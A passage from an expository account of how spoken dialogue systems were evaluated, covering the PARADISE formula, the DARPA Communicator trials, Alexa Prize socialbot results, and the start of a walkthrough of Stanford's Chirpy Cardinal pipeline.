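The other half of the score consists of costs, meaning anything a caller presumably wants less of, such as time, turns, or remarks spent on repairing misunderstandings. These come in different units, so PARADISE restates every measure as a distance from its average:

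N(x) = (x − mean of x) / standard deviation of x

For example, if calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, a call of 23 utterances scores −0.83. The full formula is then

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

where each cᵢ is a cost, wᵢ is the weight on that cost, and α is the weight on task success. To find the weights, the evaluator gives callers a satisfaction survey and runs a multiple linear regression, which looks for the weights that best predict the survey scores.

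The paper works through this with sixteen imaginary callers, eight for each system. Two measures turn out to matter, kappa and the number of repair utterances. The total number of utterances adds nothing, because the long calls are nearly always the ones with many repairs. The regression gives

Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

Among these callers the careful system has the better average kappa, 0.83 against 0.66. But it also needs 27 repair utterances per call, against about 10 for the quicker one. In standard deviations, the careful system is 0.24 above the mean on kappa and 0.69 above it on repairs, and the quicker system is the same distances below. So the scores are

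careful system: 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

quicker system: 0.40 × (−0.24) − 0.78 × (−0.69) = 0.44

The quicker system comes out ahead even though it sends more people to the wrong train, because these callers hated repairs about twice as much as they valued success. (The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and real callers might have felt differently.)

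The same calculation can score part of a call. For example, an evaluator can tag each utterance with the attribute it concerns, then score only the utterances in which a system corrects the departure city. This lets a designer compare two ways of repairing a mistake without rebuilding the whole system around each. Once an evaluator has the weights, the formula predicts callers' survey answers, so later calls do not need a survey. Walker and colleagues warn against applying weights from one task to another without checking that they still hold.

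They also admit that kappa treats all correct solutions as equal, so a system that recommends a slow local train scores as well as one that finds the express. They suggest that evaluators could replace kappa with a measure that suits the task, as Communicator did. Annotators at AT&T read each call from 2000 and marked whether the caller had completed the assigned trip, some other trip, or no trip.

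Walker, Passonneau and Boland explain the middle category in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*. They first considered counting any completed trip as a success, since a system can hardly be blamed if a caller doesn't correct it. They changed their minds after reading the transcripts, because some callers had evidently grown tired of correcting the same mistake and settled for the wrong trip.

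### Nine systems in June 2000

About 80 people from around the United States took part in the first evaluation. Each had seven assigned trips to plan, mostly simple ones, and two of their own choosing. After discarding unusable calls, the researchers had 662 left.

The survey consisted of five statements, which callers rated from 1 to 5:

- It was easy to get the information they wanted.
- It was easy to understand what the system said.
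- They knew what they could say at each point.
- The system worked the way they expected.
- They would like to use the system regularly.

The sum of the five ratings was the satisfaction score, from 5 to 25.

According to Stallard, callers thought they had completed their task in 62 per cent of calls. BBN's system had the highest figure, 80.5 per cent, but the log files show that its callers planned the assigned trip in only 70.5 per cent of calls and a different trip in another 11.5 per cent. On average, callers were slightly disinclined to use any of these systems regularly.

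Many of the failures had ordinary causes. Stallard examined 23 calls in which BBN's system had not produced the required trip. In nine of them, the caller had named a city that was missing from the system's vocabulary. Callers kept repeating the name, which lengthened the call and raised the error rate. These gaps in the vocabulary were generally trivial to fix. Another five calls failed because of recognition errors that nobody managed to correct, often in dates, such as "October twenty third" for "October twenty first".

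When the researchers applied PARADISE to the whole set of calls, four measures explained 38 per cent of the variance in satisfaction. Task completion had the largest weight (0.43), followed by recognition accuracy (0.21), the time spent on the task (−0.15) and the length of the system's turns (0.14).

This is a respectable result for a formula with four terms, but it leaves over 60 per cent of the variation unexplained. Walker, Passonneau and Boland thought that what the systems said might explain some of the rest. The log files recorded how long a system talked, but not whether it was offering flights or apologising.

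Researchers built a tagging scheme called DATE (Dialogue Act Tagging for Evaluation), which gives each system utterance three labels. The first is the speech act, such as a request for information or an apology. The second is the part of the task, such as the destination or the hotel. The third is whether the utterance is about the trip, the communication itself, or what the system can do. For example, when a system says "Leaving from Dallas" to check what it has heard, the labels are implicit confirmation, departure city, and communication. Because the systems built their sentences from a small set of templates, a program could tag them without errors.

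Adding these labels raised the explained variance from 37 to 42 per cent (the starting figure is 37 rather than 38 because the companion analysis used a slightly different model). Several of the useful labels marked progress through the booking. A system that asks about a return flight has usually understood the outward one, and callers who get that far are happier than those the system never understood, even if neither group gets a ticket. Callers also seemed to prefer systems that confirmed details explicitly, though these systems tended to collect all the details first and then check them together rather than one by one.

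It was harder to explain why users were more satisfied when the system's turns were longer. Walker, Passonneau and Boland guessed that the long turns were the ones that presented flights, so turn length indicated that the call had made progress. They tested this by removing turn length from the analysis to see whether the amount of flight information would predict satisfaction instead. It did not, and they left the question open. Sanders and Le later pointed out that the systems normally read back a long itinerary once the caller had finished booking, which supports the original guess. If the guess is right, long turns result from successful calls, and making a system more long-winded would not make its users more satisfied.

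### Harder trips in 2001

The second evaluation was designed to be more realistic. Eight of the nine groups took part, and their systems had to stay available on a toll-free number for six months. All the callers were frequent travellers, and each was assigned to a single system so that they could get used to it. Some made four calls to plan real trips. Others made ten calls, including six for assigned trips, most of which involved several cities, hotels and cars. Callers earned a bonus for completing an itinerary, because the organisers had doubted whether all the callers in 2000 were really trying.

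They also changed the instructions. In 2000 callers had read their trips from a table, and many read the entries aloud, which produced unnatural answers such as "Wednesday, October 11th, 2000". The table may also have led callers to think they should supply one value at a time. In 2001 callers listened to a recorded description and made notes.

Users made 1,242 calls: 198 for simple round trips, 350 for complex trips and 694 for real trips. The PARADISE weights were noticeably different this time.

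| Measure | Weight in 2000 | Weight in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Time spent on the task | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of system turns | 0.14 (in time) | 0.41 (in words) |
| Speech recognition | 0.21 (sentences right) | −0.17 (sentences wrong) |
| Caller and system talking at once | not in the model | −0.15 |
| Words per caller turn | not in the model | 0.04 |
| Variance in satisfaction explained | 38% | 27% |

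The same broad factors mattered in both years, which gives the method some support. But the weight on time nearly tripled, even though the subject was still travel, the survey was the same and most of the systems were improved versions of the old ones. This change supports the warning about reusing weights. Walker and colleagues suggest that callers cared more about speed once the systems were more likely to complete the task. They attribute the poorer fit to the wider mix of trips and callers.

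In *DARPA Communicator*, Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues break down the 2001 results by system. Overall, callers booked nothing in 18.6 per cent of calls, flights alone in 55.9 per cent, and flights with a hotel or car in 25.5 per cent. Only about 560 of the 1,242 calls were for trips that needed a hotel or car, so the systems arranged everything in rather more than half of those calls. Results varied widely between systems, with one failing to book anything in 36.8 per cent of its calls and another in only 11 per cent.

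The system with the 11 per cent failure rate could not book hotels or cars. Its developers, and those of one other system, had been unable to get a realistic database and had left the feature out. Callers still gave one of these two systems significantly higher satisfaction scores than two systems that could arrange a complete trip. This makes sense, since most real trips needed only flights, and calls are shorter without questions about hotels. But it is a problem for using satisfaction to measure conversational ability, because the scores could have led a developer to conclude that removing hotel and car booking would improve a system.

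Walker and colleagues compared the two years and concluded that the programme had achieved its goal of conversational interaction for complex tasks. Completion rates rose for simple domestic and international round trips and for the trips callers planned for themselves. Simple calls took about as long as before, while complex ones took longer but averaged less than the ten minutes the challenge problem allowed.

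The improvement seems real, but "achieved" is generous. The average time for complex trips appears to include the two systems that skipped the hotels and cars, and on those systems a complex trip took about as long as a simple one. The evaluation also left out much of the original scene, such as dictating an e-mail or discovering a clash between meetings.

Whether callers liked the systems more in 2001 than in 2000 depends on the measure. Walker and colleagues report higher satisfaction scores for simple round trips. Sanders and Le used only the statement about using the system regularly, because they did not think the other four measured satisfaction. The statement about understanding the system, for example, was apparently meant to test the synthetic voice, yet the same person would rate the same voice differently from call to call. When recognition worked fairly well, callers in 2001 agreed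 less with the statement about regular use than callers in 2000 did. The systems had improved, but the callers were now frequent travellers with harder trips to plan, and they may have been comparing the system with their usual way of booking.

### How much did speech recognition matter?

Some people in the programme had expected speech recognition to decide almost everything. Sanders, Le and Garofolo tested this on the calls from 2000 and 2001 in *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data*. The median word error rate fell from 24.2 per cent to 17.3 per cent, even though the 2001 callers included non-native English speakers and people on mobile phones.

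Recognition did matter. In 2000, each extra ten percentage points of word error went with a drop of about nine points in the share of calls that annotators judged complete, and in 2001 with a drop of just under seven. Completion kept falling at roughly the same rate even when the system got half the words wrong, without the sudden collapse at some level of error that the researchers had thought possible.

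They took the gentler slope in 2001 as a sign that the systems had become better at recovering from errors, and called this an important accomplishment. But in the longer analysis, Sanders and Le found that the two slopes were almost the same when they excluded calls with perfect or nearly perfect recognition and calls with more than 55 per cent of words wrong. The difference comes mostly from the very badly recognised calls, which the 2001 systems handled much better. The systems also improved in general, since at the same word error rate a 2001 system was more likely to complete the booking.

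Word error also explained only 11 or 12 per cent of the variation in completion between calls. In BBN's system, the successful calls of 2000 had an average error rate of 18 per cent and the failed ones 22 per cent, a small difference. When Sanders and colleagues picked calls from each 2001 system so that all eight had the same average error rate, about 21 per cent, the systems still differed in both completion and satisfaction. They attributed much of the difference to how well each system managed the dialogue.

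Sanders and Le looked for other factors, and in their best model the strongest predictor of a completed booking was the caller's agreement that the system had worked as expected. They took this as further evidence that good dialogue handling matters, but the evidence is weak. Callers filled in the survey afterwards, and someone who has just failed to book a flight is unlikely to say that the system worked as expected. Sanders and Le had excluded the statement about ease of getting information for almost the same reason.

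Counting errors on cities, dates, airlines and similar keywords separately predicted success no better than counting all errors alike, even though mishearing "Boston" would seem to do more harm than mishearing "please". The proposed explanation is that callers notice a wrong city and correct it, which works only if the system can recognize an ordinary sentence such as "No, I said Boston." Travel booking can tolerate many mistakes because it is clear which details must be right by the end.

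### What lasted

Communicator's most useful product was probably its collection of calls. It included logs, transcripts and callers' survey answers, so researchers could test new methods without recruiting new callers. In *Automatic Evaluation*, Hastie, Prasad and Walker used the 2001 calls to test whether a program could evaluate calls on its own. The program identified whether a call had ended in no booking, flights alone or a complete trip with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing "flights alone".

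The program did this by looking for landmarks in the dialogue. It took a system's question about where the caller wanted a hotel as a sign that ground arrangements were under way, and an acknowledgement of a flight booking as a sign that a flight had been booked. Predicting satisfaction was harder. The program's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the callers' real scores when it had the true outcome of the call, and at 0.48 when it had to work out the outcome. The tagger also needed upkeep. It had been perfect on the 2000 calls, but at first it could label only 60 per cent of the 2001 material because the developers had reworded their systems' prompts.

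PARADISE scores were also used to train dialogue policies. A dialogue policy is a rule that picks the system's next action for each state of the conversation. If the system is unsure it has the right destination, for example, the policy might confirm it, ask again, or continue without checking. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different choices over many calls, gets a score at the end of each, and gradually comes to favour the choices that led to good scores. It is difficult to decide what the score should be, and a PARADISE formula provides one that already balances success against the caller's patience. Hastie and colleagues cite earlier work in which Walker trained a telephone e-mail system this way. Other researchers later trained policies on the recorded Communicator calls, which avoided having an untrained system talk to real callers.

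Later shared tasks relied even more heavily on recordings. In the Dialog State Tracking Challenge, which began in 2013, entrants built only the part of a dialogue system that estimates what the caller wants. They received recorded calls, at first from a bus information line in Pittsburgh, and their programs estimated the caller's route, departure stop and travel time at each turn. The organisers compared the estimates with labels made by people. Because every program processed the same calls, the scores were easier to compare than Communicator's, and nobody had to pay callers for each new entry.

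Because the conversations were already recorded, the entrants' programs could not affect them. A program that would have asked a better question than the recorded system got no credit for it. The challenge therefore suited one component of a dialogue system very well but could not test the rest. Like Communicator, it also needed callers whose requests fitted into slots.

### PARADISE without a task

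PARADISE begins by defining a task and writing down the values that a successful conversation should end with, but there are no such values for a conversation with the user who remarked that she had finally watched Casablanca. An evaluator could invent an attribute called "film" with the value "Casablanca", but a system that merely recorded the title would then earn a perfect kappa without having kept her company.

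Without a key, P(A) cannot be calculated. Neither can P(E), which comes from the spread of values in the keys, so the whole first term of the formula disappears. Communicator's substitute, scenario completion, fails for the same reason. This is a serious loss, because task completion had the largest weight in the 2000 model and remained among the top three in 2001. Walker and colleagues also worried that kappa could not distinguish an express train from a local one when both got the traveller to Milano. This weakness is much greater in a chat, where nearly every choice is between acceptable replies and what matters is how much better one is than another.

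Some of the measures that count against a system in task dialogue still apply to open-ended conversation. People dislike being misheard, waiting for an answer or having to repeat themselves, whatever they are talking about. An evaluator can still count repairs over a whole conversation, but can no longer divide them by attribute. Length, however, no longer counts against the system, and counting it in the system's favor would not make it a reliable measure of quality.

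The statistical part of PARADISE carries over completely to chatbots, because standardising measures and fitting weights to people's ratings requires only measures and ratings. The survey needs editing, since "it was easy to get the information that I wanted" assumes that the caller wanted information, but "I would like to use this system regularly" makes sense for a chatbot too. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of evaluation methods, nevertheless argues that sophisticated chatbots are too complex for PARADISE to assess well, and that people use PARADISE much less as a result. Walker, Harmon and colleagues tried the approach on an Alexa Prize socialbot in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021), and their best model explained less than 14 per cent of the variance in user ratings.

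Because the Communicator systems booked travel, evaluators had evidence besides the satisfaction score. If callers said they were happy with a system that had sent them to the wrong city, an annotator could see the mistake in the log. By checking the bookings, evaluators found that some BBN callers had overestimated their own success and that a popular system could not book a hotel. Without a task, the user's rating is both what the formula predicts and the only evidence that the conversation was good.

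## How did the Alexa Prize test socialbots, and how well did they do?

The socialbots made no bookings that Amazon could check, so it asked customers to rate their conversations and timed how long each one lasted. Ram and colleagues had ruled out a Turing test because customers knew they were talking to a machine. A Loebner judge might have taken an irrelevant answer for a person's joke, but such an answer could help a socialbot only if the customer enjoyed it.

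### From application to semifinals

Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* set out each stage of the fifth contest, which ran from 2022 to 2023. Each team consisted of students from one university, advised by a member of its faculty. Applicants submitted a technical plan, examples of the conversations they hoped their socialbot would have, and an explanation of how they wanted users to feel afterwards. Amazon could choose up to ten teams, and nine took part.

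Amazon gave each university a $250,000 grant, meant to support two full-time students and pay one month of the adviser's salary. The university could spend no more than 35 per cent of it on administration. The teams also got CoBot, Amazon's toolkit for building conversational programs. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) reports that all nine teams built a basic socialbot at a three-day boot camp in December 2022. They had until the end of January to turn it into a version they could submit.

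Amazon then had to certify the socialbot. Its testers checked that the program responded suitably when a user brought up an offensive or sensitive subject. The socialbot had to speak English, and it could not ask users for personal information. In February, Amazon employees tried it for three weeks. Before the public could use it, the socialbot had to reach a minimum average rating, stay online reliably and filter out offensive content.

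Starting in March, customers could talk to the socialbots. They heard a short introduction before Alexa connected them to one, and they could stop at any time. In the first contest, Alexa then asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", and customers answered with a number from 1 to 5. Ram and colleagues had planned to collect only whole numbers, but added support for fractions because so many people gave answers like "three and a half". Customers could also leave a spoken comment for the team.

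Amazon assigned customers to socialbots at random, but not always in equal shares. Early in the 2017 contest, it sent more customers to the better-rated socialbots, because quality varied so much that an even split would have given many people a bad experience. In the semifinals, every socialbot received the same share. If a socialbot stopped responding properly or said something offensive, Amazon took it offline for at least six hours.

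The teams changed their programs throughout the contest. They received ratings and comments every day, so they could try something new and drop it within the week if customers disliked it. This was very useful to the students, but it means that a team's average over a whole contest combines results from different versions of its program.

Some changes improved a socialbot's results without making it any better at conversation. Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018), in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, report that teams twice added games and quizzes in 2017 to get longer conversations and higher ratings, and that the average number of turns jumped both times. A customer who likes trivia may play for a long time and give a good rating, but a program can ask trivia questions without understanding much of what she says. Both times, Amazon told the teams to remove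 the games, and it banned such games from 2018. Under the 2023 rules, it could also disregard ratings from conversations that broke such a ban.

The semifinals of the fifth contest ran from 8 May to 23 June 2023, and only ratings from the last fourteen days counted. The two socialbots with the highest average ratings went to the finals. Amazon could choose up to three more based on their relevance, coherence, interest, speed and scientific merit.

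In 2021, the eventual winner would have been eliminated in the semifinals if customer ratings alone had decided the finalists. According to Hakkani-Tür, in *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge Year IV*, three teams qualified on those ratings: Emory University, Stanford University and the University of California, Santa Cruz. Amazon added Czech Technical University, which won, and the University at Buffalo, which finished third.

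### Interactors and judges

The finals were closed to the public. Interactors chosen by Amazon talked with the socialbots about popular topics, while separate judges followed each conversation without knowing which team's socialbot was speaking. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) describes the 2017 finals, which had three finalists, three interactors and three judges. Each interactor talked with each socialbot twice, so the judges heard six conversations per finalist. The 2018 finals used more interactors and judges.

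In the 2018 finals, according to Khatri and colleagues, three judges listened independently, and each signalled when the conversation was no longer coherent or engaging enough to continue. Once two had signalled, the clock stopped and the judges gave their ratings. The length of a conversation in the finals therefore depends on the judges' patience, while outside the finals it depends on the customer, who may stop because she is bored or because dinner is ready.

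The finals also showed Amazon's scientists what the socialbots still did badly. In 2018 the finalists had become better at listening and staying on a topic for several turns, but they struggled when an interactor made several points in one long remark, and their replies needed more variety. Five years later, Johnston and colleagues found that finalists still often tried to change the subject before the interactor was ready.

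### The conditions for $1 million

In 2023 the students on the winning team shared $250,000, down from the $500,000 that the winners received in 2020 and 2021. The second team received $50,000 and the third $25,000. Amazon also introduced separate prizes for scientific innovation, in the same three amounts.

The largest reward was a research grant of $1 million for the winning team's university. Amazon would pay it only if the socialbot in first place met both of these conditions:

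- its composite score was 4.0 or higher
- at least two-thirds of its conversations with the interactors lasted at least 20 minutes

The composite score was normally the average of the judges' ratings over all of those conversations. But Amazon reserved the right to include the socialbot's average customer rating from the last fourteen days of the semifinals, an audience vote, or both, each with the same weight as one judge.

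Suppose three judges give a socialbot average ratings of 3.9, 4.1 and 4.0. Their mean is exactly 4.0, which is just enough. Now suppose customers gave the same socialbot an average of 3.5 in the semifinals and Amazon decides to count this as a fourth judge:

composite score = (3.9 + 4.1 + 4.0 + 3.5) / 4 = 3.875

The socialbot fails even though the judges' opinion of it has not changed. The three judges would have to average about 4.17 to offset the customers' 3.5. The highest-rated socialbot in the 2020 semifinals averaged 3.70, so including customers' ratings would probably have lowered any score close to passing.

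The second condition depends on how many conversations reach 20 minutes, not on their average length. With six conversations, as in 2017, four would have to last that long. A socialbot could meet the condition with an average of under 14 minutes if the other two conversations ended after a minute each. A socialbot with three 40-minute conversations and three 10-minute ones would fail, despite averaging 25 minutes.

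Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize* states this condition more loosely, as two-thirds of "customer interactions". That would have been a far harder test, because half of all customers in the 2017 semifinals ended their conversations within 1 minute 35 seconds, whereas interactors had come to have a conversation.

### Results of the five contests

The finals columns below show the judges' decisions. The columns to their right show data from ordinary customers, except the response error rate, which comes from human annotators who marked the socialbots' replies. Durations are in minutes and seconds, and a dash means that the sources named in this section do not give the figure.

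| Contest | Winner | Finals score | Average finals duration | Customer rating | Median duration | 90th-percentile duration | Response error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board, University of Washington | 3.17 | 10:22 | 2.87 (all, end of semifinals); 3.45 (finalists, before finals) | 1:35 (all) | 5:43 (all) | 11.2% (finalists, before finals) |
| 2018 | Gunrock, University of California, Davis | 3.1 | 9:59 | 3.19 (all, semifinals) | 2:08 (all) | 9:58 (finalists) | about 11% (all, end of semifinals) |
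| 2020 | Emora, Emory University | 3.81 | – | 3.47 (all, semifinals); 3.71 (best week) | in a chart only | 12:19 (finalists) | 9.5% (finalists, semifinals) |
| 2021 | Alquist, Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14:14 | 3.56 (best week) | in a chart only | 11:17 (finalists) | – |
| 2023 | GauchoChat, University of California, Santa Barbara | not announced | not announced | 3.50 (best week) | – | 9:08 (top socialbot) | – |

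"Best week" here means the highest seven-day average that any one socialbot had at the end of the feedback period before the finals.

The finals scores do not rise steadily. Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020) reports a score of 3.81 for Emora, far above the others and 0.19 short of the score needed for the grant. Stanford came second in 2020 with 3.17, the same score that had won the first contest, and Czech Technical University came third with 3.14. A single strong entry, or a panel that particularly liked it, seems a better explanation for Emora's score than a sharp improvement in socialbots generally.

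Conversations in the finals did become longer. The winners of the first two contests averaged about ten minutes, and the 2021 winner averaged more than fourteen. The University at Buffalo's *UB team earns bronze in Alexa socialbot competition* (2021) reports that the university's socialbot, Proto, averaged 14 minutes 45 seconds with a score of 3.16. Proto came third, although its conversations were longer than the winner's.

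Customer ratings and finals scores in the Alexa Prize both run from 1 to 5, but they are separate measures. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal placed second in 2021 with an average customer rating of 3.58. The winner, Alquist, had a finals score of 3.28, and Proto, in third place, had 3.16. Chirpy Cardinal's finals score must have been between those two, at least 0.3 lower than its customer rating.

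The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions. The winning score fell slightly between 2017 and 2018, from 3.17 to 3.1, while Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize winner is the University of California Davis* reports a 10 per cent rise in the average customer rating during the semifinals. The 0.07 drop means very little, because the panels had changed and each judge heard only a few conversations. The customer ratings come from many more conversations and are a better guide to whether the socialbots improved.

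### The reference socialbot

However, customers also change. Someone who was charmed to hear a loudspeaker give an opinion about films in 2017 might find the same opinion dull a year later and give a lower rating, even if the program had not changed.

In 2018 Amazon began to correct for this by keeping the previous winner running and sending it a small share of customers. Gabriel, Liu and colleagues call this program the reference socialbot in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*. If customers have become harder to please, they should give lower ratings to the old program as well as the new ones. The difference between a new socialbot's rating and the reference socialbot's in the same weeks should show how much the technology has improved.

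In the run-up to the 2018 finals, customers rated all three finalists above Sounding Board, the 2017 winner, and rated the best of them more than 5 per cent higher.

One weakness is that a socialbot needs current information. A program that still discusses last year's films and news will seem worse every month, even to a customer whose standards haven't changed. Amazon refreshed the data behind the reference socialbots in 2018 and 2020, which reduced this problem but meant that each was no longer quite the program that had won.

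### Rising ratings, 2017 to 2020

In the first contest, the average rating of the three teams that would reach the finals rose from a low 2.77 at the beginning to 3.45 by the end. Ratings varied widely by subject. In the weeks after the semifinals, conversations about science and technology averaged 3.60, while those about arts, the lowest-rated subject of the contest, averaged 2.14. A typical conversation with a finalist had eleven turns and lasted less than two minutes.

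The socialbots in the second contest were better from the start, and Khatri and colleagues give much of the credit to CoBot, which was new that year. Teams could use it to build a basic socialbot in weeks, while the 2017 teams had needed months. New entrants averaged a rating of 3.35 one week into the semifinals, which the 2017 teams had taken nine weeks to reach. Five of the eight teams had also competed before, and every team could read the papers from the first contest.

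By the end of the 2018 semifinals, the median conversation lasted 2 minutes 8 seconds. Khatri and colleagues calculate that this was 53 per cent longer than a year earlier, but the increase is only 35 per cent when measured from the median in Amazon's paper on the first contest.

The error rates are harder to compare. Khatri and colleagues put the 2018 average nearly 20 per cent below the 13.22 per cent "seen at a comparable time in 2017", but Ram and colleagues had reported rates between 20.8 and 28.6 per cent for the 2017 semifinals. The definition also changed. In 2017 the annotators looked for incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate replies, whereas Gabriel and colleagues define the rate by only the irrelevant or inappropriate ones. The table's error rates may therefore reflect changes in the marking as well as in the socialbots.

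The third contest produced the clearest gains. The average rating across all teams in the semifinals rose from 3.19 to 3.47, an increase of 8.8 per cent. People who returned for more conversations gave ratings 8.4 per cent higher than in 2018, so novelty among new customers does not fully explain the rise. The 90th-percentile length of the finalists' conversations rose from just under ten minutes to just over twelve. Customers spent more than 240,000 hours talking to the socialbots, compared with 60,000 in 2018.

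Progress looks smaller when the 2020 socialbots are compared with the reference socialbot, Gunrock, the 2018 winner, which was still running with fresh data. In raw ratings, the best socialbot of the 2020 semifinals was 8.5 per cent ahead of the best in 2018. But only three of the five 2020 finalists had higher ratings than Gunrock over the full semifinals. In one week in June, after the competition had closed, the finalists averaged between 3.56 and 3.73 and Gunrock averaged 3.56, which puts the best finalist about 5 per cent ahead. Gunrock may have kept improving after its own semifinals, or customers may have become a little more generous. The 2020 semifinals took place in March and April, at the start of the pandemic, when people had unusual things to talk about and perhaps more need of company.

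Annotators who read the conversations also found a modest improvement. They sorted each reply into one of five classes, from "poor" (for example, incomprehensible or showing that the socialbot had not understood) to "excellent" (accurate, complete and hard to recognise as a machine's). With the classes scored from 1 to 5, Gunrock's replies averaged 2.88. Three finalists scored slightly higher, at 2.96, 2.94 and 2.90, and two scored lower, at 2.78 and 2.74. The annotators judged 65 per cent of the finalists' replies coherent and 62 per cent engaging, compared with 64 and 62 per cent of Gunrock's.

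The newer socialbots had improved in at least one way that these averages do not measure. Films were the subject of 37 per cent of interactions with Gunrock in 2020, but only 5 to 20 per cent of those with the finalists. This suggests that the finalists could talk about more subjects and had less need to steer people towards a favourite one.

### The decline of 2021

Average ratings in the first week of the fourth contest were 37 per cent higher than in the first week of the third, partly because every team could now use a response generator that Amazon had trained on earlier Alexa Prize conversations. But ratings levelled off early in the semifinals and then fell. Hu, Liu and colleagues report in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* that by the end of the semifinals ratings were 4.1 per cent lower than at the same point in 2020. They write that performance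 had "deteriorated across the board", and the finalists' 90th-percentile conversation duration had dropped by about a minute.

Amazon's public comments were more positive, although ordinary customers were having shorter conversations than the year before. In VentureBeat's *Amazon taps its socialbot challenge to boost conversational AI*, Prem Natarajan, a vice-president at Alexa AI, points to average duration as a sign of "great strides in the coherence and fluency of interactions". The winner's average of over fourteen minutes in the finals was longer than the averages of 2017 and 2018.

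One of the two main explanations Hu and colleagues offer is that returning teams spent their time on experiments. The Emora team replaced much of the system that had won in 2020 with one that turned users' sentences into logical statements but could handle fewer of the things people said. Alquist's developers relied less on scripted content, which had worked well for them in earlier contests, and more on neural response generation. Hu and colleagues do not consider these experiments a mistake, since Amazon founded the prize to encourage research.

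The other explanation is that customers had come to expect more. The evidence is that the reference socialbot, now the 2020 version of Emora, was rated 9.7 per cent lower than at the end of the previous year's semifinals, a bigger fall than the 4.1 per cent for the new socialbots. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the competitors had improved relative to the old winner, but that stricter customer ratings had hidden their progress.

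But Hu and colleagues point out that the reference socialbot's knowledge was out of date, so part of the 9.7 per cent may have come from stale conversation. Customers' expectations also do not easily explain the annotators' results. The annotators applied the same five classes as the year before, yet their average rating for the finalists' replies fell from 2.88 to 2.46. Such a large drop suggests that the replies had become worse. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

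The experiments did not ruin either team's chances. Emora still qualified for the finals on customer ratings, and Alquist won.

### Screens and language models in 2023

Customers began talking to the fifth group of socialbots in March 2023, when text chatbots based on large language models were already open to the public. Many of the teams used such models. The contest also added pictures and text for customers whose Alexa devices had screens, and Amazon held the finals entirely on those devices.

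Johnston and colleagues write in their conclusion that ratings that year were "lower across the board" than in 2021. This seems to conflict with their statement earlier in the paper that the best scores had passed those of 2021 by the finals.

Both can be true because they refer to different measures. The first fits the finalists' average rating, which for most of the contest differed from the 2021 average by only 0.1 or 0.2. The second refers to the highest daily score that any finalist had received in the preceding week. This is the best of 35 daily averages (five finalists over seven days), so one lucky day can raise it. The best average over a full week is steadier, and it was 3.50 just before the 2023 finals, compared with 3.56 in 2021. The top scores had changed little by that measure, so "across the board" is too strong.

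The durations have a similar problem. Johnston and colleagues report that the longest 90th-percentile durations ended up above those of 2021, but they give 9 minutes 8 seconds for the start of the finals, compared with 12 minutes 7 seconds two years earlier. The 9:08 figure may be for the highest-rated socialbot, in which case another socialbot could have had longer conversations.

*Stevens Team Wins Second Place in Amazon Alexa SocialBot Challenge*, from Stevens Institute of Technology, quotes the team's adviser, Jia Xu, as saying that conversations with the latest version of its socialbot, NAM, lasted 35 minutes on average. This is the team's own figure, and it is so much higher than Amazon's that the two must come from different groups of users or different ways of measuring.

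Customers using devices with screens seem to have chatted longer. In their conversations, the top weekly rating was 3.54 and the 90th-percentile duration was 14 minutes 27 seconds. Pictures may have kept them interested, but customers who own a screen device and respond to an advertisement on it may also already be keener to chat.

Johnston and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to rising expectations, because so many people had by then heard of or tried chatbots that could discuss anything. This is more plausible for 2023 than for 2021. But the large language models also made the socialbots slower to answer, and customers gave lower ratings when they had to wait. New teams started about 0.3 points lower than the new teams of 2021, which Johnston and colleagues put down to the work of adding language models to their socialbots. The new teams caught up before the semifinals. The paper's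 discussion of performance includes no rating for an older socialbot running alongside the new ones, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from customers' higher standards and how much from the socialbots' own faults.

Amazon announced in 2023 that GauchoChat had won and that no team had met the conditions for the $1 million grant. It did not give the winner's score or the length of its conversations, so it is unclear whether GauchoChat fell short on its score, the 20-minute requirement, or both.

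## How were the socialbots built, and which designs worked best?

GauchoChat, the 2023 winner, used a large language model to write its replies. In the earlier contests, according to Johnston and colleagues, teams needed carefully hand-written conversation paths on popular topics to earn competitive ratings, and they generally used neural response generation only for what the paths did not cover. Under both approaches, several modules typically each proposed a reply, and the socialbot then chose one.

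### From a remark to a reply

Suppose a user says, "I finally watched Casablanca last night. Have you seen it?" Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, which first competed in the 2020 contest, is a good system to follow from here, because Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020) describe its machinery in detail in the first of two papers called *Neural Generation Meets Real People*. (The candidate replies below are invented.)

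Amazon's speech recogniser sends socialbots text without capitals or punctuation, such as "i finally watched casablanca last night have you seen it". The socialbot Chirpy Cardinal uses a grammar toolkit to split this into sentences. A separate classifier detects questions so that the program can add question marks. The team did this because its text generator, which used the language model GPT-2, was much more likely to answer a question that ended in a question mark.

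Another classifier labels what the user is doing, such as giving an opinion, complaining or answering yes. It has to consider the socialbot's last line, because "Tiger king" is an opinion after "What is the best show?" but a plain statement after "What is the last show you watched?" Hand-written patterns also detect requests to start or drop a topic, such as "stop talking about minecraft".

The students first trained the labelling classifier on about 10,000 examples from Gunrock, the 2018 winner. It had an F1 score of 0.78 on Gunrock's conversations but 0.53 on Chirpy Cardinal's. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed labels. Adding more than 40,000 examples that the classifier had labelled raised the score on Chirpy Cardinal's conversations to 0.54. The students then labelled 2,407 examples by hand, and the score rose to 0.81.

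Next, the program has to work out what "casablanca" refers to. It looks for Wikipedia articles that other articles link to with that word, and finds at least the film and the Moroccan city. It scores each one:

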